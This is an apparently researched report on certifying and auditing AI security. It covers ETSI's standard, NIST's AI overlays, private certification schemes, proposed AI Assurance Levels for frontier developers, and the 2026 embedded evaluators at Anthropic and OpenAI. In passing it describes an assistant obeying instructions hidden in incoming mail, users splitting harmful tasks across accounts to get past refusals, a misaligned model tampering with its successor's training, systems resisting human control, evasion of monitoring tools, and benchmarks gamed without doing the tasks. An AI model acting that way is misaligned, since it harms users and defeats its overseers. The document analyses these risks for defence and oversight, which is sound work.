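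The standard relies on records to deal with poisoned training data. Under provision 5.2.4-2, developers must document where public data came from, how they obtained them and how the model uses them, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". The standard recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. These records do not stop an attack, but without them a developer might never know whether it was affected. If researchers later report that someone tampered with a website for two weeks in March, a developer with such records can check whether it copied the site during those weeks.

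Finally, provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the firm cannot just file the model developer's published results. But it does not specify which evaluations to run, how many attacks to include or what result is good enough, so the firm with 20 test messages and the competitor with 5,000 would both meet the requirement.

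### How much the supplier still decides

This last gap also appears elsewhere. Provision 5.1.2-2, which comes closest to setting a minimum level of resistance, requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, meaning inputs crafted to make a model fail. Taken literally, this is more than anyone can currently promise, so an auditor would have to decide how much resistance is enough. It is also unclear whether an auditor could measure that resistance.

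Other provisions leave the decision to the company. System operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Developers must protect confidential weights with "proportionate" measures. A company could use these phrases to defend weak protection, much as it can by accepting a risk under ISO/IEC 27001. The standard that contains these provisions also advises companies to recognise that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems even with controls in place.

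The requirements are so general that none of the 72 provisions mentions indirect prompt injection, although the introduction gives it as a reason for the standard. Several provisions do apply to it, including those on checking inputs and limiting permissions. The provision on threat modelling (systematically searching for ways to attack a system) gives three other attacks as examples: data poisoning, model inversion (inferring training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

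The standard goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001 by setting some requirements that companies can't use a risk assessment to avoid. Developers must publish hashes, have a vulnerability disclosure policy that tells outsiders how to report a security flaw, and maintain separate environments for building and adjusting models. A developer has either met each of these requirements or it hasn't. The standard therefore sets a minimum for how companies build and document AI systems. It is much further from setting one for how well the finished systems resist attack, which is what the small shop most wants to know.

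### From a British code to a European standard

The requirements began as voluntary guidance. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidelines for developing secure AI systems. The British government then consulted on a code of practice in 2024 and published it in January 2025. According to Wired-Gov, a news service for the British public sector, the ETSI standard builds on both documents. In slides for a workshop during Poland's presidency of the EU, Cadzow also traced the earlier specification, TS 104 223, to the British consultation. The final standard's definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, wording left over from the British code.

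ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and adopted a revised version as a European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Companies need not follow it unless a law, contract or customer requires it. The British government planned to update its code, on which the specification was based, to match the standard.

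A certifier also needs an agreed way to assess conformity, since strict and lenient auditors could interpret "appropriate measures" differently. ETSI assigned this task to another specification, TS 104 216. The standard already cites it for guidance on evaluating AI systems, but in January 2026 Wired-Gov described it as still in development. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives companies examples. ETSI has also announced a report that will apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary, and has published a method for assessing systems continuously, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*.

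### The American route

NIST, which wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, is adding AI to two security documents that organisations already use. The first is its Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance that divides security work into six functions and 106 desired outcomes. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December, goes through all 106 outcomes to identify what AI changes about each.

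For every outcome, the draft proposes three priority ratings, one for securing the organisation's own AI systems, one for using AI in defence and one for resisting attackers who use AI. A 1 means high priority, a 2 moderate and a 3 "foundational", which does not mean that an organisation may neglect the outcome. For example, understanding which services the organisation depends on gets a 1 for securing AI systems, because staff need to know which parts of the business rely on AI, how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them.

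Where AI raises no special issue, the draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". In the column on securing AI systems, this is the only advice for four of the first eight outcomes. Those eight concern governance, such as the organisation's mission and risk objectives, where AI probably changes the least. Still, the phrase supports the view that a company with a good security programme has already done much of the work. The draft assumes that its readers have such a programme.

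Megas and colleagues describe AI vulnerabilities as harder to predict, identify and verify than those of other computer systems, and some as inherent in the model or its training data. They also call their priorities subjective. They leave the term "AI" undefined so that the document will stay useful as the field changes. That is sensible for guidance, but a certifier would need to know which systems the requirements cover.

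The second document is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies select controls from it for their own systems, and it is far more detailed than Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. NIST is writing overlays (adaptations of the catalogue to a particular kind of system) for AI. According to an annotated outline (NIST, 2026), its staff start from a taxonomy of attacks on AI and find the controls that counter each attack. They assume that an organisation already applies the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a ready-made selection for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. They then tailor the controls to specific uses of AI, starting with a model that predicts machine breakdowns and one that screens job applications.

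The control on least privilege (AC-06) is an example of tailoring. It is already in the moderate baseline and limits users and programs to the access their tasks require. Under the overlay, organisations should consider giving separate identities to the process that trains the model, the service that runs it and the software that monitors it, and should restrict each account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. ETSI's provision on permissions contains the same idea, but the overlay is detailed enough that an engineer could configure accounts from it and an auditor could ask for the list of accounts.

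The outline covers 11 controls in this way. NIST adds explanation to all of them but doesn't change the requirements themselves. It suggests values for only one control, which would have organisations scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals they set themselves. Six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that followed the overlay would have to do more than that baseline requires, but all six come from the existing catalogue. This strongly supports the view that AI is software with some new weaknesses.

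This support comes from a favourable case, though. The outline covers predictive AI, which produces forecasts and classifications. NIST described the outline's list of controls as incomplete and asked whether it should create new ones. Overlays for generative AI and for agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are to follow in separate volumes. The shopping assistant and most worries about prompt injection fall under those later volumes.

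Neither project had produced a final text by late 2026. Comments on the draft profile closed on 30 January, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The overlays are behind schedule. NIST had planned to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it postponed the first two volumes to between April and June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. In October 2026, the newest draft on NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was still the January outline.

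The titles are unfamiliar because an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaces "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" and "SI". The COSAiS overlays became COSIS on 20 October, and the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. Documents published earlier keep their names, so anyone looking for the American requirements has to search for both the old and new names.

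Even the finished overlays will be voluntary, and NIST calls them a starting point. A federal agency or a large customer could make them binding by writing them into a contract, and an assessor could then check each control. Until that happens, the overlays, like the AI Risk Management Framework, offer suppliers good advice but give the small shop no certificate to ask for.

### Whether old controls are enough

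Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 object that a common list goes out of date. NIST's overlays, for example, start from the 2025 edition of its attack taxonomy. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). NIST may have to revisit its mapping before it finishes the first overlay. Participants at a NIST workshop in January 2026 had already raised the issue of the Cyber AI Profile's stability over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

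The objection is weaker than it looks, because the most useful requirements do not depend on a particular attack. Limiting what the assistant can open protects shoppers against new hostile messages as well as known ones. The ETSI standard's rule on permissions suits agents well, although the standard has no provision specifically about them. A list of known attack phrases would go out of date within months, and neither ETSI nor NIST has tried to write one.

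More seriously, some systems need dangerous permissions to do their job. The shopping assistant needs access to only one shopper's orders at a time, but an office assistant that reads its owner's e-mail and sends replies needs access to the whole mailbox and the right to send messages. Both permissions satisfy provision 5.1.2-6 because the assistant cannot function without them. If it obeys an instruction hidden in an incoming message, it can forward private correspondence to a stranger without exceeding its permissions.

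To detect unauthorised commands, NIST's outline recommends checking inputs in much the same way as for SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a website. Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection. They send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But a language model has no equally dependable way to keep instructions separate from other text. The ETSI standard requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for cases where it isn't, which implies that some flaws can't be fixed.

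The two sides could agree on much of this. Existing controls still work for weights, training data, accounts and connections to other systems, and a common minimum would save buyers a lot of reading. But if a model takes instructions from strangers' text and can act on them, a company can meet every requirement and still run an unsafe product. The value of a common baseline therefore depends on what share of the market consists of assistants like the shop's rather than the one in the office. The office kind is becoming more common because suppliers are giving their products more permissions.

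### ISO/IEC 27090 and the private schemes

ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 27090, which is meant to give guidance on security threats to AI systems, and they sent a draft to the national standards bodies in 2025. It belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company certified to that standard could easily use it when assessing its risks. But like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, it is guidance and cannot support a certificate on its own.

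Private organisations have moved faster. HITRUST, an American organisation whose certificates are common in health care, introduced a security certification for deployed AI systems in late 2024. A company adds up to 44 AI requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. An approved outside assessor tests the controls, and HITRUST reviews the work before issuing a certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the underlying assessment. This scheme follows the software view most closely, because a company cannot obtain the AI certificate without the general security assessment.

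The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register called STAR, where cloud suppliers publish how they meet its controls. In 2025 it added STAR for AI, based on a catalogue of 243 control objectives. At the first level, a supplier publishes its answers to a questionnaire, and no outside audit is required. The second level adds an outside audit and builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Buyers therefore need to know a supplier's level to tell whether its listing required an outside audit.

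AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents, from a company that also arranges insurance for them. Security is one of its six areas, alongside data and privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The certificate lasts a year, and testers try out the agent at least every three months. This is closer to what the small shop wants than an audit of documents, because the testers observe how the product behaves. The company also revises the requirements every quarter to keep them current, so two certificates issued a year apart may cover different requirements.

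Each scheme gives buyers a certificate or a public entry to ask for, which neither the ETSI standard nor NIST's drafts do by themselves. But the schemes differ in their requirements and in the depth and frequency of their checks. A buyer comparing a supplier that has a HITRUST certificate with one that has an AIUC-1 certificate therefore still has to read both sets of requirements.

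## The case for auditing frontier developers from the inside

The firm with the shopping assistant can restrict access to its database and test its own product, but it cannot see how well the model's developer guards the weights, what went wrong in the developer's internal tests, or whether managers released the model over their staff's objections. Many other firms may depend on the same model and know just as little about its developer.

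In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed that independent auditors examine frontier developers with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors would verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. They would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, because a company could pass a check of its claims by claiming very little, for example only that it had considered safety before a release.

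That month Brundage also launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) summed up its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading "their own homework". According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from people who work at AI companies. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a research institute that will also run some pilot audits. It does not plan to become a large audit firm.

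The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available, mainly those that keep their weights secret. It therefore doesn't cover the firm with the shopping assistant, but it probably covers that firm's supplier.

### Why published documents and checklists fall short

The people who write developers' published safety reports know the models best, but their employer gains from an early release. Outside researchers have no such interest, but most get only the same access as any customer. Brundage and his co-authors expect public information to become less useful over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, and they already withhold details that could help criminals get around safeguards.

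Their main warning about self-assessment is the Boeing 737 MAX, two crashes of which killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

A checklist completed by outsiders would remove the conflict of interest, but a company that knows the criteria can still work towards them without reducing the underlying risk, and the criteria may go out of date. The proposal therefore borrows from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems. Good testers look for weaknesses that nobody has listed and combine several small ones into a serious attack.

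Brundage and his co-authors still want standards. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let auditors adapt the methods.

### What the auditors would examine

The proposal names four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is the use of AI to do harm, such as committing fraud or developing a biological weapon. Unintended system behaviour includes an agent permanently deleting important files or a system resisting human control. Information security covers the theft of weights, research secrets and customer data, as well as sabotage of the models. Emergent social phenomena covers harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

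Information security is the only one of the four that leading developers' policies, the new state laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all include in full. An audit limited to security would therefore be the easiest to agree on, but it would leave out many of the concerns behind the proposal.

Eight principles describe how the audits should work. Auditors should cover all four categories and assess the company as a whole. They should state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, have deep enough access to support those conclusions, and keep monitoring after the first report. They should also be independent experts, use methods that another auditor could repeat, and explain the results clearly.

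To assess the whole company, auditors combine evidence about its models and the systems built around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. The hardware matters because a developer that cannot account for its computers may be running something it has not disclosed, or may not know what its own staff are running. The study of governance covers who can approve a release, who wrote the safety documents and what those people stood to gain.

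### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who has spent three weeks with a model should claim less certainty than one who has spent three years inside the company. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving auditors more access than the one before. The last column gives the proposal's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible |
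|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; an overview of safeguards; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attacks, document review, interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the one in use, comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
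| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights and internals of all models; training data; any system, process or decision | Automated monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the whole infrastructure; facilities and staff at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring tools | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

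Auditors at AAL-1 would not find a second model that a developer had secretly trained without safeguards, because they largely take the company's word for what exists. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but they cannot rule out capabilities that take great skill to bring out or differences between the documents and what staff do. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

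At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect negligence, basic security failures and test results the company selected to look good. They could confirm, for example, that managers followed the company's release procedure for a particular model. But they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss the second model too.

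The interviews at this level may be more useful than the documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Auditors would have a good chance of finding the secret model only at AAL-3. They would compare the computing power the company owns with the work it has declared, and a large undeclared training run would show up as a gap between the two. They could detect most concealment and corner-cutting, but not collusion between several parties or a sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring tools. The paper concedes that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

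AAL-4 is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, and it takes ideas from the verification of arms treaties. At this level, auditors should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

The level describes only how far others can trust the auditor's conclusion, which an ordinary pass or fail leaves out. A high level therefore doesn't mean that a company is safe, and an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that its safeguards are terrible. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, such as those that have recently built a system no more than three months behind the best.

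### How a correct finding can mislead

In a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss why AVERI wants auditors to assess organisations instead of single models. An auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined and still give readers a wrong idea of the whole. The proposal calls this an abstraction error. One version arises when the company changes its system after the audit, but three others can mislead readers even if the system stays the same.

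The first is to audit only the best-behaved system. A developer has many models at once: the public product, earlier versions, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and tools for its own staff. Auditors could correctly find that the public chatbot refuses to help with break-ins and cannot reach sensitive data, while the company's engineers might be using a stronger model with fewer restrictions and permission to change the company's own code. A problem with that model could do far more damage than a problem with the chatbot.

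Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case from an evaluator's experience. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Long before any customer used it, a misaligned model might also tamper with its successor's training. Apollo Research wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing does not depend on that.

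The second error is to assume that safe components make a safe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but carry out the same task when a user splits it into innocent-looking steps across several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this, and developers have since found real attackers doing it. An auditor who tested each conversation separately would have found nothing wrong. Judging components separately can also make a company look less safe than it is, because strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low.

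The third concerns security most directly. A developer may protect its public service with strict logins, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse, but leave its model weights on poorly secured research servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections. An audit of the public service alone would be accurate but would miss the weights, which are the company's most valuable asset. According to Brundage and his co-authors, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

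### How this differs from an ISO/IEC 27001 audit

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit already avoids part of the third error, because it examines the organisation and its handling of information instead of the product. But the company chooses the scope, so a developer can leave out its researchers. Under the proposal, the audit report has to list what the auditors excluded and why. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone justifies leaving it out.

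The two audits also treat sensitive records differently. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit may still go ahead if the client withholds them. Brundage and his co-authors would have auditors draw negative conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This rule is sensible for frontier developers because their most sensitive records are often the most important to an audit.

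At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests and attack its systems, neither of which an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor has to do. They would also spend months on the audit instead of a few weeks.

Finally, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has no grades, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the auditors had full access or worked around large gaps. An AAL gives the buyer at least a rough idea of how much the auditors could see.

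One clear advantage of ISO/IEC 27001 is that its auditors know which requirements they are checking. Frontier AI, by the proposal's own account, has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria. In the meantime, auditors would combine laws, standards, good practice and the company's own policies, which are often vague about the safeguards the company is committing to. An auditor might therefore establish with great confidence that a company follows a weak policy. ISO/IEC 27001 has much the same problem, because companies set their own acceptable level of risk. The assurance level would not help, because it doesn't measure how demanding the criteria were.

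The two methods can be combined. Some leading developers already undergo conventional security audits, and the proposal would give the lead auditor access to the findings. The lead auditor could then concentrate on what those audits tend to cover poorly, such as protecting model weights and defending against attacks specific to AI.

### Audits and pilots up to December 2026

At the end of 2025, Brundage and his co-authors concluded that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Evaluators often had only days with a new model and rarely more than a few weeks. British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But the authors knew of only one staff interview, and even in the deepest pilots they knew of, outsiders mostly tested through the API, read a limited number of internal documents and relied on the company's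 statements for the rest.

They nevertheless count one of these projects among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. OpenAI tried something similar with its open model gpt-oss, asking outside reviewers to read drafts of the risk assessment and recommend changes.

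Outside evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let them work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove some information.

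The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed three weeks later. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

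This assessment shows that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer and publish something within weeks. It was not designed to evaluate how well Anthropic protects its weights, so a buyer interested in security learns little from it.

OpenAI moved more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the accord six companies signed with the White House in September.

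Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that under that accord SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so some auditors may start work before their clients have decided what those standards are. The standards may also differ between companies.

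METR's place inside Anthropic resembles the embedded auditing found at the higher levels. Brundage and his co-authors suggest embedding auditors as a simple way to keep an audit up to date, much as regulators place their own staff at large banks and American nuclear power plants. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. The 2026 arrangements rest on agreements between each developer and the evaluators it chose. They are probably closest to AAL-2, at least at Anthropic, though neither company has presented them as an audit at a stated level.

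### Cost, confidentiality and goodwill

The authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers could easily afford this, but a small one might drop a product rather than pay for the audit. The authors reply that a company should pay for a high level only where an error would do serious harm, and that automation and shared tools could lower the cost.

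They take the competitive effect more seriously. If audits are voluntary, careful companies bear a cost that careless ones avoid. The authors hope that business customers and insurers will favour audited developers, but they doubt that market pressure alone can get every developer audited, since some hardly sell to businesses.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. An auditor who can see the weights could leak them, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and his co-authors point to company mergers, where separate teams already study a rival's secrets under strict rules. AI auditors could work on monitored computers at the developer's premises, with each team seeing only part of the sensitive material. Technical methods can also let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute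 have tried one such method, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

These measures protect the developer during the audit, but the public still needs to learn something about the findings. Under the proposal, the company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to leave out.

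Critics think any right to remove information gives the developer too much power. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects decisions about redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right from the start has already failed on safety.

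Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed the most important evidence, so readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. But they know that evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it, which is more than they usually learn from a company's own safety report. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent of Anthropic.

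Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Embedding auditors could make the problem of social ties worse, since auditors who share an office and socialise with a developer's staff may find it hard to criticise them.

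Brundage and his co-authors largely accept this diagnosis. They write that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and may feel pressure to soften their findings. They propose standard contracts, public registers of conflicts of interest, and ways of paying auditors that keep them independent of the companies they audit. They also want public authorities to supervise the auditors and, eventually, to consider making audits compulsory.

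None of this was in place when METR began working inside Anthropic. So Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything and lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, the precedent Amodei cites. But an auditor without such powers can still discover that a company's public claims are false and say so. If Anthropic then ended METR's access, customers and investors would have good reason to ask why. The threat of exposure is much weaker when evaluators have narrow access, because a developer can avoid an embarrassing finding by keeping them away from the problem.

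## The case against relying on certificates for AI

Supporters of certified management systems, technical baselines and embedded auditors all want to give outsiders a finding they can rely on. Sceptics agree that an AI company should assess its risks, restrict what its assistant can open and let in competent outside inspectors. But they object to issuing a certificate based on the results, because they expect buyers and regulators to treat it as proof of more than anyone can currently know.

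Critics of relying on certificates make four independent arguments: the science of measuring AI security is too young, certification rewards paperwork, having a certificate makes people less watchful, and the cost falls hardest on small firms.

### No meter for AI security

Gary McGraw, who has written eight books on software security and co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies the security of machine learning, supports the first argument. The institute's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998. The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended it on his blog as a "good report" (*On AI Security*, 2026).

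McGraw's institute treats security as a property of a whole system, so a score for one part cannot measure it. Publishing a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, also contaminates it, because later models may have seen the tasks in training. The institute cites researchers at Berkeley who showed that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Many benchmarks measure how well a model performs security work, such as finding flaws in code, but a model that excels at this can still follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail.

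This is a problem for anyone writing a pass mark into a standard. Suppose the shopping assistant resists 4,990 of 5,000 hostile messages. That result does not give the probability that a shopper's order will leak next year, because real attackers do not pick their messages at random from the test set. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) also reports a warning from Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails holds against every hostile prompt. Any pass mark a committee chose would therefore be a guess, and putting it in an international standard would give it authority it had not earned.

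Some public bodies have shared this caution. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function" (quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers a narrower idea, certifying the methods that AI assurance firms use, and concludes that the market is not mature enough. Good practice is still emerging, so a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products.

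Advocates reply that early security standards were also crude and improved with use. McGraw's institute says that in 1998 the software industry concentrated on one type of bug and on trying to break into finished programs. Practitioners later learned to analyse code and designs, and then to assess how companies build software, using schemes such as the Building Security In Maturity Model. The institute thinks a similar approach will "probably" work for AI.

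Ordinary security has no reliable measure either, yet companies still certify to ISO/IEC 27001. Hardly any security metric has solid theory or evidence behind it, and many lack a clear scale or unit, according to research reviewed in *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021). Waiting for better measures also lets suppliers keep selling insecure systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends putting requirements in place before vulnerable systems spread, and revising them regularly. NIST has listed shared testing methods among the matters "urgently needed and ready for standardization", according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

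This reply works well for certificates that cover a company's processes. An auditor can check without a meter that a company tests its assistant and acts on the failures, and McGraw's institute itself recommends good assurance processes. The reply is much weaker for certificates that cover a product's resistance to attack. Programmers in 1998 could usually fix a bug once they had found it, but that may not be possible with prompt injection. The history of software security is therefore a limited guide to how quickly AI security will improve.

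### Paperwork instead of protection

Auditors have a fixed number of days, and documents are the easiest thing to check, so sceptics fear that companies will put their effort into documents. They most often cite SolarWinds, a software company whose build system attackers compromised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 attestation throughout, and calls certification "evidence of a management system, not of security". The breach shows that a company can satisfy its auditors while attackers are in its systems, but one case cannot show whether certified companies do better or worse than others.

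For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers rely on AI. Two of them, both in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off. Three said that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and that AI systems needed real-time technical assessment. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such views are.

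Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed another 15 people, this time from AI auditing, evaluation, standards and training. Many welcomed standards because they make clear what an auditor should cover. But some felt that standards often limit both the audit process and its results. An auditor who has to check every clause may not have time to look for weaknesses the standard doesn't mention.

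Defenders of certification would fix this by adding technical requirements, as operators of industrial control systems already do. Those operators use ISO/IEC 27001 for management and a separate series, IEC 62443, for the system's architecture, its components and the level of security each part needs. Surve and colleagues found little high assurance behind a passed audit, but they still call conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 an essential baseline for governance.

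*AI Security Priorities* suggests how to write such requirements for AI. A standard on monitoring, for example, should specify how quickly the system must detect an attack, how many false alarms are acceptable and how much activity it must cover. An auditor could check those numbers, and a company could not meet them with a well-written policy alone. The first argument limits this remedy, however. An auditor can measure how long the shop's staff take to notice a planted test attack, but not how many real attacks go unnoticed.

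### What the gap analyses found

A company might also follow a framework faithfully and still be exposed because the framework leaves something out. Researchers use gap analyses to look for such omissions. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and the AI and data protection toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

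Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted every "security concern", which they defined as a recommendation that could compromise security if someone implemented it as written. For example, the British toolkit suggests that organisations map their data flows but does not require it, and NIST's framework does not define "acceptable limits". The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, then used both ratings to sort the concerns into four risk levels.

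The researchers counted 136 concerns and reported that NIST's framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75 per cent and the British toolkit 80 per cent. "Unaddressed" is misleading, because the study's formula calculates the share of concerns that the researchers rated as high or extremely high risk. The formula does not account for whether another passage, or a competent security team, would deal with them. The reported percentages also do not match the study's counts, as the table shows.

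| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high risk | Published share | Share from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

On the counts, the three documents are almost level, so the study gives no good reason to rank them.

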